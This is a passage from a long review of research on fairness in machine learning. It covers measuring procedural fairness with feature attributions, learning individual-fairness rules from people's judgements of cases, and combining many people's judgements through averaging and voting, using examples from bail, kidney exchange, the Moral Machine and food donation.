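Later researchers have tried to measure procedural fairness without a survey. In *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021) still selected features but used statistics instead of people's judgements. Their method looks for features that maximise accuracy minus a penalty for unfairness, which they measured in six ways. The developer sets the weight of the penalty.

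*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond the choice of inputs to examine how a model uses them. It argues that a list of inputs cannot establish whether the decision process is fair, and that surveys are expensive and hard to repeat for every new task, and may give different results in different populations. It defines a model as procedurally fair if the model applies similar reasoning to similar people from different groups.

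To test this, they use feature attributions, which score how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. Suppose a man and a woman submit nearly identical loan applications. If income has an attribution of +4 for him and +1 for her, the model treats the same information differently. They select 100 pairs of similar people from two groups and measure how far the attributions for one group differ from those for the other. They then shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large. This p-value is the fairness score. A score near 1 means the two sets of attributions look alike, and a score of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

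The researchers checked the measure on one artificial and eight real datasets. Models they built to be unfair scored 0.012 or less, while models they built to be fair scored at least 0.94 on every dataset but one. The exception was a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, where the score was 0.525 because there were too few similar people to compare. A high score can also mislead, because the test missed some unfair models when the researchers used too few pairs.

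They also trained a model on Broward County data that included race. It scored 0.619, so it passed the test, although the rates of positive predictions for African-American defendants and others differed by 24 percentage points. They present this as a counterexample to the approval share, since the model uses a feature that people consider unfair but its decision process does not clearly favour either group. The example is convincing only if procedural fairness means treating groups consistently, and someone who thinks courts should never consider race will still object to the model.

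Attributions can help find features that stand in for others. The researchers gave the artificial dataset a protected characteristic and a second feature that was almost a copy of it, and their method identified both in all ten runs. In real data, the features it identified often varied from run to run. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that common attribution methods divide importance between a protected characteristic and the features correlated with it, which can hide the source of discrimination. It also describes experiments in which researchers made race look unimportant in the attributions while the model still discriminated.

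Some newer methods change how a model learns. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) penalise a model during training if its attributions for a person differ from those for the most similar person in the other group. When the training data were biased, this made the process more consistent and reduced the difference in outcomes between the groups. Training for demographic parity instead produced a model that favoured the disadvantaged group to offset the bias in the data. A developer with biased data may therefore have to choose between equal outcomes and a consistent process. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) compare each person with the average member of each group who had the same true outcome, and penalise the model if its attributions depend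 on which group they use.

None of these newer methods uses people's judgements of what is fair. Of the eight measures of procedural fairness listed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, only the approval share does. Researchers still have to make choices that a survey might have informed. Wang and colleagues built their fair models from real data using only features whose correlation with the protected characteristic was below 0.10, or below 0.20 for two datasets with high correlations. They also had to decide which groups to compare and what makes two people similar. Most people in the 2018 bail survey considered it unfair to use the arrests of defendants' friends and relatives, but a bail model could use them and still pass Wang and colleagues' test, as long as it used them in the same way for black and white defendants.

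## Learning a fairness rule from people's judgements of cases

Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what makes two people similar before they could test whether a model reaches its decisions about similar people in the same way. Other researchers have tried to learn this similarity from respondents. They show someone a series of cases, ask which ones deserve the same treatment, and use a program to find a rule that fits the answers. Respondents don't need to name the features they care about or understand what an error rate is, but the program has to predict their answers for all the cases they haven't seen.

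### Individual fairness and its missing measure

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea of treating similar people similarly into a mathematical condition. For a decision with two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, it is:

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the chances that applicants x and y get the loan. The distance d(x, y) runs from 0, if the two are alike for the purposes of this decision, to 1, if they have nothing relevant in common. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. The lender can choose whichever model serves its interests best, as long as every pair of applicants meets this condition.

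The condition limits how differently people can be treated, but it doesn't determine who is treated well. A lender that refuses everybody satisfies it. Two advertisers could also satisfy it with the same measure of creditworthiness, even if one targets people with good credit and the other targets people with bad credit. The condition also doesn't ensure demographic parity if the measure places two groups far apart.

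The framework therefore depends on the measure d. Dwork and colleagues said that one of its most challenging aspects was justifying the assumption that such a measure is available. They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision.

### Comparisons by a human judge

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed obtaining the measure of how similar people are from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. The arbiter answers easy questions, such as whether Ann is more like Ben or Carl, and hard ones, such as how far apart Ann and Ben are on a scale from 0 to 1. Few people are used to giving such numbers consistently, so the method uses the easy questions where it can.

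It also exploits the fact that underestimating a distance is safe. If two people are really 0.5 apart and the learned measure puts them at 0.3, the model has to treat them more alike than necessary, but it never breaks the condition. Ilvento obtains underestimates by comparing everyone with one representative person, r:

estimated distance between x and y = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

Suppose Ann is the representative, Ben is 0.2 from her and Carl is 0.5 from her. Ben and Carl must be at least 0.3 apart, because otherwise going from Ann to Carl through Ben would be shorter than going directly. The estimate is therefore 0.3. The program uses easy questions to sort everyone by distance from Ann, then hard questions to get numerical distances at a few points in the ordering. Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 easy questions. The number of hard questions grows much more slowly than the number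 of people.

A single representative can hide large differences. If Ben and Carl are each 0.5 from Ann, their estimated distance is 0, so the model has to treat them identically even though they could be up to 1 apart. To address this, Ilvento uses several representatives and takes the largest estimate for each pair. For people the arbiter has never seen, the method learns to predict whether each is more than a certain distance from a representative. Its guarantees for new people assume that a program can learn this from the available features.

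The learned measure can still contradict the arbiter, for example by placing Ann closer to Carl when the arbiter said she is more like Ben. This doesn't violate individual fairness, which never requires treating different people differently. But as Ilvento points out, a tax system that treated the richest and poorest alike and the middle class differently would probably seem unfair.

Ilvento's work is theoretical and had no real or simulated respondents. The main results assume a single arbiter, or several who agree on everything, whose answers are consistent and never change. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes the method as learning from "consistent humans". A second version lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide and make small errors in the numbers. This is more realistic, since people in the kidney studies wavered mostly on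 close calls. The workload is still a problem, because at 60 questions per session, as in those studies, 10,000 comparisons would take one person about 167 sessions.

### "Treat these two alike" as a constraint

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do without a measure of distance. They give the example of the tennis player James Blake, who reacted to a penalty against Serena Williams by tweeting that he had said worse to umpires and escaped one. Blake compared two cases without stating a general rule. In the same way, a respondent can require a model to treat two people alike, or to treat one at least as well as the other, or can leave the pair unconstrained. A program then searches for the most accurate model that respects the answers. For a pair that the respondent wants treated alike, the constraint is:

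|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ γ + α

The tolerance γ is the difference the developer allows for every pair, and α is any excess over γ for this particular pair. The developer also limits the average excess. If that limit is zero, the model has to keep every pair within the tolerance.

Suppose a model gives one defendant a 0.7 chance of a high-risk label and another a 0.3 chance, a respondent has judged the two alike, and the tolerance allows their chances to differ by at most 0.1. The gap is 0.4, so the two chances must move 0.3 closer together. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest change that does this, which here moves each chance by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45. The table shows the model's expected number of mistakes about the pair after this change.

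| Who reoffends | Expected mistakes at 0.7 and 0.3 | Expected mistakes at 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first defendant | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Only the second defendant | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Both or neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The constraint makes the predictions more accurate if the model ranked the two defendants' risks in the wrong order, and less accurate if it ranked them correctly. If 70% and 30% are also their true chances of reoffending, the constraint raises the expected error rate for the pair from 42% to 48%.

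The two defendants can still receive different labels, so the respondent does not fully get what they asked for. If the tool draws each label separately, the chance of different labels falls only from 58% to 50.5%. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that limiting probabilities is a looser requirement than what people mean when they ask for equal treatment.

The researchers tried the method with 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the Broward County data. The students were shown each defendant's age, sex, race, charge and record, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of the pairs, about two thirds of the total. The researchers then trained models on each student's constraints.

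Without constraints, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. With them, the error rate rose to as much as 50%, depending on the student and the tolerance. Some students' constraints barely reduced accuracy. For other students, satisfying the constraints was no better than mixing the most accurate model with random guesses. Students who asked for more constraints generally got less accurate models (the correlation was 0.69 at a tolerance of 0.3). But even among students who asked for about 16 constraints, error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points, so it also mattered which pairs they chose.

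The highest error rates may exaggerate how much accuracy a tool must lose to satisfy people's requests for equal treatment. About 46% of the defendants reoffended, so a tool that called everyone low-risk would satisfy every request and be wrong 46% of the time. An error rate of 50% therefore suggests that the program, which relied on a heuristic, did not always find the best model. On the other hand, the researchers tested the models on the same data they had trained them on, which usually makes models look more accurate than they are.

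When the researchers pooled all the constraints, they found that a model could be as accurate as an unconstrained one if it violated the constraints by about 25% on average. They inferred that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. That doesn't follow from an average, because small violations of many constraints could produce the same figure.

### Asking people for the tolerance

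Shah asked people what the tolerance should be, whereas Jung and colleagues varied it themselves. Annotators first judged whether the defendants in each pair were similar, without being shown their race. There were 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Ten people judged each set, and they agreed moderately well. Shah fitted a distance measure to the majority answers. Thirty black and 30 white respondents then each saw 200 pairs that the measure counted as similar, and judged whether the difference between the two defendants' risk scores was acceptable.

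The typical black respondent stopped accepting differences at 0.039 and the typical white respondent at 0.063. The evidence that the two groups differ is weak, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.14 for two ways of summarising the answers. Both limits are well below the 0.1 in the example above.

Shah then compared models that predict reoffending. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

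| Model | Accuracy | Pairs over the respondents' limits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a tolerance of 0.10 | 68.1% | 22.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained with the respondents' limits | 67.2% | 3.4% | 0.218 |
| First model, with scores squeezed towards 0.5 | 68.1% | 0% | 0.244 |

Training with the respondents' limits removed most of the violations and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, a much better trade-off than most of Jung's students got. But the last row shows that removing violations may achieve little. Squeezing shrinks each score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of what it was, so 0.7 becomes 0.52 and 0.3 becomes 0.48. No pair then exceeds the limits, yet every defendant stays on the same side of 0.5. If a court jails everyone above 0.5, it jails the same people as before, and the judge learns almost nothing from the scores.

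There are two further reasons for caution. The models in this comparison measured similarity partly with COMPAS scores, which the annotators had not used, so the limits applied to slightly different pairs from those the annotators had in mind. The annotators also compared defendants only within each racial group. Shah points out that such constraints would allow a model to score everyone in one group 0 and everyone in the other 1.

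### Asking what people deserve

Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, compared people by what they deserve rather than by how similar they are. They started from equality of opportunity, an idea from economics that what people get may depend on what they deserve but should not depend on their circumstances. A decision process is fair in this sense if equally deserving people have the same prospects of benefit, whatever their circumstances.

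Many existing fairness measures are special cases of this idea. For example, equalized odds is the case where desert depends only on whether a person reoffends, circumstance is the person's group, and benefit depends only on the prediction. Yaghini and colleagues wanted respondents to define all three.

Ninety crowdworkers each answered 55 questions about defendants based on the COMPAS data. Five asked whether a feature may affect the decision, 25 asked which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and 25 asked which of two would benefit more from their decision. The program then found the weights that best explained each person's choices, much as the Bradley–Terry model did for kidneys. The researchers chose 25 of each comparison because, in simulations, the program needed about that many to recover a respondent's weights well. The table gives the average weights. A positive weight means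 that the feature made respondents judge a defendant more deserving or better off.

| Defendant | Desert | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Is not white | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Is male | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Is under 25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Faces a felony charge | −0.46 | −0.09 |
| Has prior offences | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Reoffends | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Has a high-risk label | – | −0.43 |

The seriousness of the charge affected people's answers slightly more than whether the defendant went on to reoffend. Equal error rates and calibration, the two measures in the COMPAS dispute, don't depend on the charge, so neither fits these answers.

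Participants' stated views on race and gender conflict with their choices. Most participants called race morally irrelevant, and on average they called gender irrelevant too, though with less confidence. Yet their choices favoured women and people who were not white. A rule built from both the views and the choices would treat race as morally irrelevant and also as a reason for leniency. By the average weights, a white defendant under 25 deserves about as much leniency as an older defendant who is not white and has the same record.

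Some participants may have contradicted themselves, but the format may also have contributed. The two defendants never differed in more than two respects, and participants had to pick one, even if only as "possibly" more deserving. A participant shown two defendants who differed only in race could not answer that they deserved the same. In the kidney experiments, too, people who had to choose expressed preferences, though many of them would have flipped a coin if allowed.

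Answers also differed by political views and age, which the averages don't show. Liberals, who made up 65% of the sample, gave race a relatively large weight, while conservatives gave it almost none. Younger participants favored more leniency for young defendants, and older participants favored slightly less. Yaghini and colleagues presented the study as a demonstration and did not recommend settling moral questions by crowdsourcing.

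### Learning how much accuracy to give up

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, keep the group fairness measures but learn how much each one matters to a person. The respondent compares whole models by their error rates in each group. The researchers assume that the person prefers the model with the lower cost:

cost = (1 − λ) × weighted errors + λ × weighted gaps between groups

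Here λ is the importance of equality, from 0 (only errors matter) to 1 (only gaps matter). Suppose model A has weighted errors of 0.30 and a weighted gap of 0.20, while model B has weighted errors of 0.35 and no gap. The two models score equally when λ is 0.2, so a person who prefers B must have a λ above 0.2. The next question tests a higher value, and each answer narrows the range.

The program has to learn the weights for errors and gaps as well as λ. It starts with comparisons between models that treat all groups identically, so only the errors can matter. Next it varies the rates of some groups while the others all receive the same label, which reveals how much the person minds each kind of gap. Finally it searches for λ. The researchers proved that this method closely approximates the person's standard as long as the person makes mistakes only when two models are nearly equally good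 by that standard. The formula does not fit a person who would reject any gap above a fixed limit, whatever the gain in accuracy.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method only on simulated respondents, whose answers always followed randomly chosen weights. The program recovered these weights almost exactly, but that mainly confirms the mathematics. At the precision they used, the method needs several hundred answers even with two groups and two possible predictions.

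*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first trial of this kind of elicitation on people, using a simpler version without groups or fairness. Ten people aged 25 to 28, six with a master's degree or doctorate, compared cancer-diagnosis programs that differed in how many cancers they caught and how many healthy patients they cleared. About 20 comparisons were enough to estimate the risk of cancer above which each person would want the program to raise an alarm. The estimates ranged from 3% to 36%.

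Each participant then made 15 further choices, and their estimated standard predicted between 73% and 100% of them. It is hard to tell how good this is without a simpler method for comparison. Everyone thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, so a single rule based on that might also have predicted many of the choices. The interviews are better evidence for the approach, because none of the ten could confidently say how many times worse a missed cancer was, and they found it easier to compare two programs. This suggests that a person could also have a usable view about λ without being able to state it, but nobody in this study had to trade accuracy for equality.

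### Retraining a model from lay feedback

Developers can also use people's corrections to change the model directly, without first learning a separate fairness rule. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, asked 58 lay people to assess the fairness of individual loan decisions by a credit-rating model, then retrained the model with this feedback and measured the effects on its accuracy and on several fairness metrics.

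In an earlier study, *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), users suggested changes to a model's feature weights. Together, the changes made the model fairer as measured by disparate impact, which compares groups' rates of favourable outcomes, but some users' changes made it less fair. A user who lowered the weight of income because it seemed irrelevant might have made the model fairer by their own standard but less fair by this measure. The researchers recommend also testing users' feedback against the users' own criteria, and suggest that users might give more effective feedback if they could see how each change affects the fairness measures. Seeing this would help users who want equal outcomes, but it could also lead other users to follow the displayed measures instead of their own standards.

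Correcting individual decisions may not change a model's later decisions much, because the model can fit a few new examples without changing its general pattern. Suppose a bank retrains its model on 1,000 past applications, and a customer has corrected the decisions on ten of them. The other 990 still reflect the old decisions. The bank could count each correction 50 times, but then one person's ten answers would have about a third of the total influence, and any mistake among them would also count 50 times.

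### Language models as respondents

These methods need so many answers that a developer might use a language model to supply them instead of asking people. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that language models rarely express indecision.

People's own answers also vary, which makes such a substitute hard to assess. On the contested kidney choices, even a program that always predicted each person's usual answer would match only about 86% of new answers, compared with 99% on the easy choices. A language model could therefore reach a high average by getting the easy cases right. A useful test would report contested cases separately and compare the model's answers with those of particular people, because a model that always gives the majority's answer doesn't show what a dissenting person thinks.

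### Answers that conflict, run out or don't fit

These programs produce a rule even when a person's answers conflict. Suppose a respondent to Jung and colleagues' full questionnaire says on Monday that a model must treat Ann at least as well as Ben, and on Friday that it must treat Ben at least as well as Ann. Together, the two answers require the model to treat them alike, which the respondent never said. Since treating everyone identically satisfies any set of such constraints, the program never reports a contradiction, and the only sign of the conflict is lower accuracy. In Yaghini and colleagues' program, conflicting choices shrink the weights, so a person who keeps changing their mind about race gets a similar weight on race to someone who doesn't care about it.

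Even perfectly consistent answers cover only a tiny share of the possible cases. The 5,829 defendants in Jung and colleagues' data form about 17 million pairs, and each student saw 50 of them. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method can guarantee individual fairness for every pair from a sample. Jung and colleagues instead proved that, with enough data, the *average* violation among new people will be close to the average in the sample. This is useful to a regulator who monitors a whole system, but it doesn't guarantee a particular defendant the same treatment as someone with the same record.

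More answers don't help if the program can't represent the person's reasons. Someone may think that the police arrest black people too readily and that a court should therefore give less weight to their prior offences. The adjustment should then be large for a black defendant with ten prior offences and zero for one with none. Yaghini and colleagues' formula adds up a fixed weight for each feature, so it can only represent this view as the same bonus for every defendant who is not white. Some of the weight that participants seemed to give to race may have come from such reasoning. A more flexible formula could express this reasoning, but fitting it would require more answers.

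Sometimes the data don't include the relevant fact. Ilvento describes a college applicant who took a year away from school. An arbiter would want to know whether the reason was illness or a suspension, but a program given only the gap has to treat an applicant who was ill the same as one who was suspended. If arbiters agree about such cases and the program still can't learn to follow their judgements, Ilvento suggests that the decision may always need human oversight.

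## Combining many people's judgements into one rule

A hospital or a court needs a single rule for everybody, so a model of one person's judgements is not enough. Developers have three common ways to combine many people's judgements: fit a model to each person's choices and average the models, pool everyone's answers and fit a single model, or keep the individual models separate and take a vote among them on each new case. The best-known projects using these methods are about self-driving cars, kidneys and donated food, so they are only indirect evidence about bail or credit.

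### Averaging 1.3 million models

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each visitor judges 13 dilemmas, such as whether the car should kill its five passengers or a doctor and a cat crossing on a green light. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a program that chooses for the car.

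They described each outcome by 23 features, including the number of victims, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. For each visitor, the program learned a weight for every feature, much as the Bradley–Terry model did for kidney patients. The researchers then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights, because a car about to crash has no time to score the outcomes with every set. The car picks the outcome that scores best on the averaged weights.

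In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the separate models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure only how closely the averaged model matches the vote, not how well the separate models represent the visitors. Each visitor gave only about 14 answers, fewer than the number of weights in their model. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features, models learned from 30 answers per voter led to the right collective choice 84.3% of the time, and models learned from 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time.

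The researchers expected much of the inconsistency in people's answers to cancel out. Averaging does cancel random errors, but it also cancels real disagreement. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. The ox had a true weight, whereas an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority's view, which in parts of Europe includes prejudice against Roma.

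No car uses the program. Noothigattu and colleagues called it a proof of concept, meant only for use when every technical and legal solution has failed. They also acknowledged that some of its features, such as the victims' gender and profession, were contentious.

### Public opinion as a tie-breaker for kidneys

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets allow the same number. For example, two patients may both be able to swap with the same third patient, but only one of them can. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's judgements only to break such ties.

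The researchers first asked 100 crowdworkers which patient characteristics ought to count and which ought not to. Eighty said age should count, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Habits such as drinking came second (53) and general health third (44), well ahead of dependants (18). The researchers kept the top three and gave each two values, which made eight kinds of patient. Another 289 crowdworkers then judged all 28 possible pairs. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons, and a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

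The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers, fitted one Bradley–Terry model and simulated five years of exchanges 20 times. About 61.7% of patients found a match with or without the new tie-breaker, but with it the most favoured kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

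Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using such scores as weights, because preferring a young patient to an old one 90% of the time doesn't mean that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, and the results hardly changed. But this means the size of a majority hardly matters either. If there were only two kinds of patient and 55% of people preferred the first, the algorithm would break every tie in favour of the first.

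This system was also never deployed. Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange. They thought a real exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

### Letting models vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations that can use it, and finds volunteers to drive it there. Its staff had chosen the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing a matching algorithm with three members of staff, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer).

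Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in size, distance from the donor, time since their last donation, and the poverty, income and access to food in their area. A program learned a model from each participant's answers. Those who continued also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished every session, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their written rule. One man chose his written rule although it predicted 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he trusted his more than his answers.

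For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With 100 organisations, a model gives 99 points to the organisation it ranks first, 98 to the second and none to the last, and the organisation with the most points overall comes first. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were only three staff members, each had about 15 votes in 100, while each recipient organisation had three.

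Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = all equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are clear improvements, but the vote may not explain all of them. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so donations can be spread more evenly without consulting anybody. The researchers did not test an algorithm built from the staff's models alone, which would have shown what the other groups' votes added. In practice, the algorithm would recommend twelve organisations, and a member of staff would choose among them. The researchers built this tool into the charity's software and tried it with participants,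 but left daily use as the next step.

Participants said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer, though the study had no comparison group of people who had not taken part. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

### What happens to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined averaging mathematically. They imagined a population of two groups, each unanimous, and asked how often the smaller one gets its way when they disagree.

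Suppose 60 people think only waiting time should decide who gets a kidney, and 40 think only years of life gained should. In 100 cases, one patient has waited longer and the other would gain more years. The table shows how many of these cases each rule decides in each group's favour.

| Rule | Waiting-time group (60 people) | Years-gained group (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 100 | 0 |
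| Average of the weights, honest answers | About 63 | About 37 |
| Average of the weights, strategic answers | 100 | 0 |
| Median of each weight | 100 | 0 |
| Proportional rule | About 60 | About 40 |

The averaged rule gives waiting time a weight of 0.6 and years gained a weight of 0.4. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, with waiting time pointing right and years gained pointing up. The two groups' arrows are then 90° apart, and the averaged arrow is 33.7° from the majority's, because the tangent of that angle is 0.4 / 0.6. Feffer and colleagues assume that the differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction. Under that assumption, the minority wins 33.7 / 90 of the disputed cases, or 37%, and a minority of 10 people would win 7%.

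Honest averaging therefore gives a minority less than its share, but in this example the minority still wins some cases. The count also doesn't show which cases those are. The averaged rule follows the 40 people when the difference in years is more than one and a half times the difference in waiting time, measured on a common scale. These are presumably the cases they would mind losing most.

The minority does worse the more the groups' views conflict. If 60 people want to put younger patients first (a weight of +1) and 40 want to put older patients first (−1), the average weight is +0.2, and the combined rule always favours the younger patient. Participants in the food project disagreed in this way about whether to prioritise larger or smaller organisations.

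People can also gain by misstating their views. The 60 could claim that years gained should count against a patient, with a weight of −0.67, and lower their stated weight on waiting time to 0.75. The average weight on years gained would then be 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4 × 1, which is about zero, so only waiting time would count. The 40 could do no better than to keep telling the truth. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. There is no stable outcome if the groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things.

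Lee and colleagues thought such tactics were virtually impossible in their project, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. That is a good reason to think an organisation could not rig a particular donation, but a weaker reason to rule out a steady bias, such as an organisation far from most donors claiming that distance should not matter. Neither paper tested whether people do this.

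Using the median of each weight instead of the average stops any one person from gaining by lying, but it gives the majority everything it wants even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using that person's rule removes any reason to lie and gives each group a chance of prevailing that matches its size. But if the draw happens only once, one person's views determine the outcome of all 100 cases.

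### Proportional rules, separate votes and discussion

A proportional rule can work by keeping a tally of points for each group. In the kidney example, the two groups could gain 0.6 and 0.4 points before each case. The group with more points decides the case and then loses one point, so the first group decides three of every five cases. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) applied proportional voting rules to Moral Machine answers, grouped by country, in runs of 100 decisions.

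Such a tally may be unfair to patients even though it is fair to the groups of voters. In two identical cases in a row, the kidney may go to the patient who has waited longer in the first and to the other patient in the second, only because it was the other group's turn. A court could hardly explain to a detained defendant that someone with the same record was released because it was a different group's turn.

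A fixed rule avoids this problem. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) finds that a single set of weights can give groups proportional influence over the long run. In the kidney example, changing the weights from 0.60 and 0.40 to about 0.58 and 0.42 would let the minority win 40 of the 100 cases. Adjusting the weights can correct a modest shortfall like this, but it can't reconcile people who want opposite things. If age is the only factor, no weight can put younger patients first in 60 cases and older patients first in 40.

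Giving more votes to the people a decision affects most is another way to protect them. If each of the 40 people in the example had two votes, they would outvote the 60. But someone has to decide who deserves the extra votes, and in the food project the participants gave most of them to the staff. The project's software also showed how each group had ranked an organisation, so a dispatcher could see that recipients objected to a choice even when they had lost the vote.

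Feffer and colleagues doubted that any voting rule alone could resolve conflicts of values, and recommended adding discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports trials of combining the two with Kultur Komitee, a Swiss citizens' committee that funds cultural projects, and vTaiwan, a public forum on policy. The committee used a proportional method that gives each voter an equal share of the budget to spend on projects they support. A budget is easier to divide than a decision about bail, because a minority can fund a small project of its own.

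### Negotiating over fairness measures

Luo and colleagues studied discussion about fairness itself. They recruited 18 people without a background in AI and gave each an hour with a dashboard that explained eight fairness measures for a credit-rating model. Each person then ranked their top three. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, which requires equal rates of good ratings among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as employment. Six put counterfactual fairness first, which requires that a rating stay the same if only the applicant's recorded age, gender or foreign worker status changes. Five put consistency first, a measure of individual fairness, and these counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it had matched most people's choices in the experiments on crime and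 skin cancer.

The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people who had chosen different measures, and gave them an hour to agree unanimously. One person did not attend.

- Team 1 eliminated measures by majority vote until it was split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussing both, it agreed to use the first by default and the second if an applicant complained.
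- In Team 2, everyone explained their choices and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It finally combined conditional statistical parity with both individual measures, including consistency, which only one member still wanted.
- Team 3 held a debate, which two members dominated. It agreed to apply counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

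The unanimity requirement gave power to team members in the minority, since a majority vote in Team 2 would have dropped consistency. But the teams agreed by combining measures, which is easy when nobody has to build a model that satisfies them all. They did not find out whether one model could do so, or how much accuracy it would lose. The teams also set no limit on the acceptable difference between groups, although people's limits in the individual sessions had ranged from 0% to 30%. Team 1's plan would do little for applicants who never learn that they have grounds to complain.

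This study, published in a journal in April 2025, is one of very few in which real participants had to combine their fairness judgements. In *I think this is fair*, each participant worked alone and took about 110 minutes to choose and rank their measures. At that rate, preparing 1,000 people to vote would take more than 1,800 hours. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) calls for research on how people's understanding affects group discussions about fairness, which matters because a confident member can mislead a team.

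### Choices made before anyone votes

The result of a vote depends on who takes part. The food project left out the people who eat the food. The charity had no contact details for them, and most didn't know where their food came from, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. The Moral Machine counted the answers of whoever visited its website, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the project was originally meant to describe people's opinions. Visitors had little reason to think they were voting on how cars should behave.

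Counting everyone equally is also a choice. An average over all Moral Machine visitors gives the most influence to countries where the site was popular. If each country had one vote instead, a country with 101 answers would count as much as one with a million.

Changing the list of options can change the winner even when no voter changes their mind. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example that also applies to food charities. Half the voters rank five charities in the order X, U, V, Y, W, and the other half in the order Y, W, X, U, V. The table shows the Borda points from one voter of each kind.

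| Charity | All five open | U and V closed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Y | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| U | 3 + 1 = 4 | – |
| W | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| V | 2 + 0 = 2 | – |

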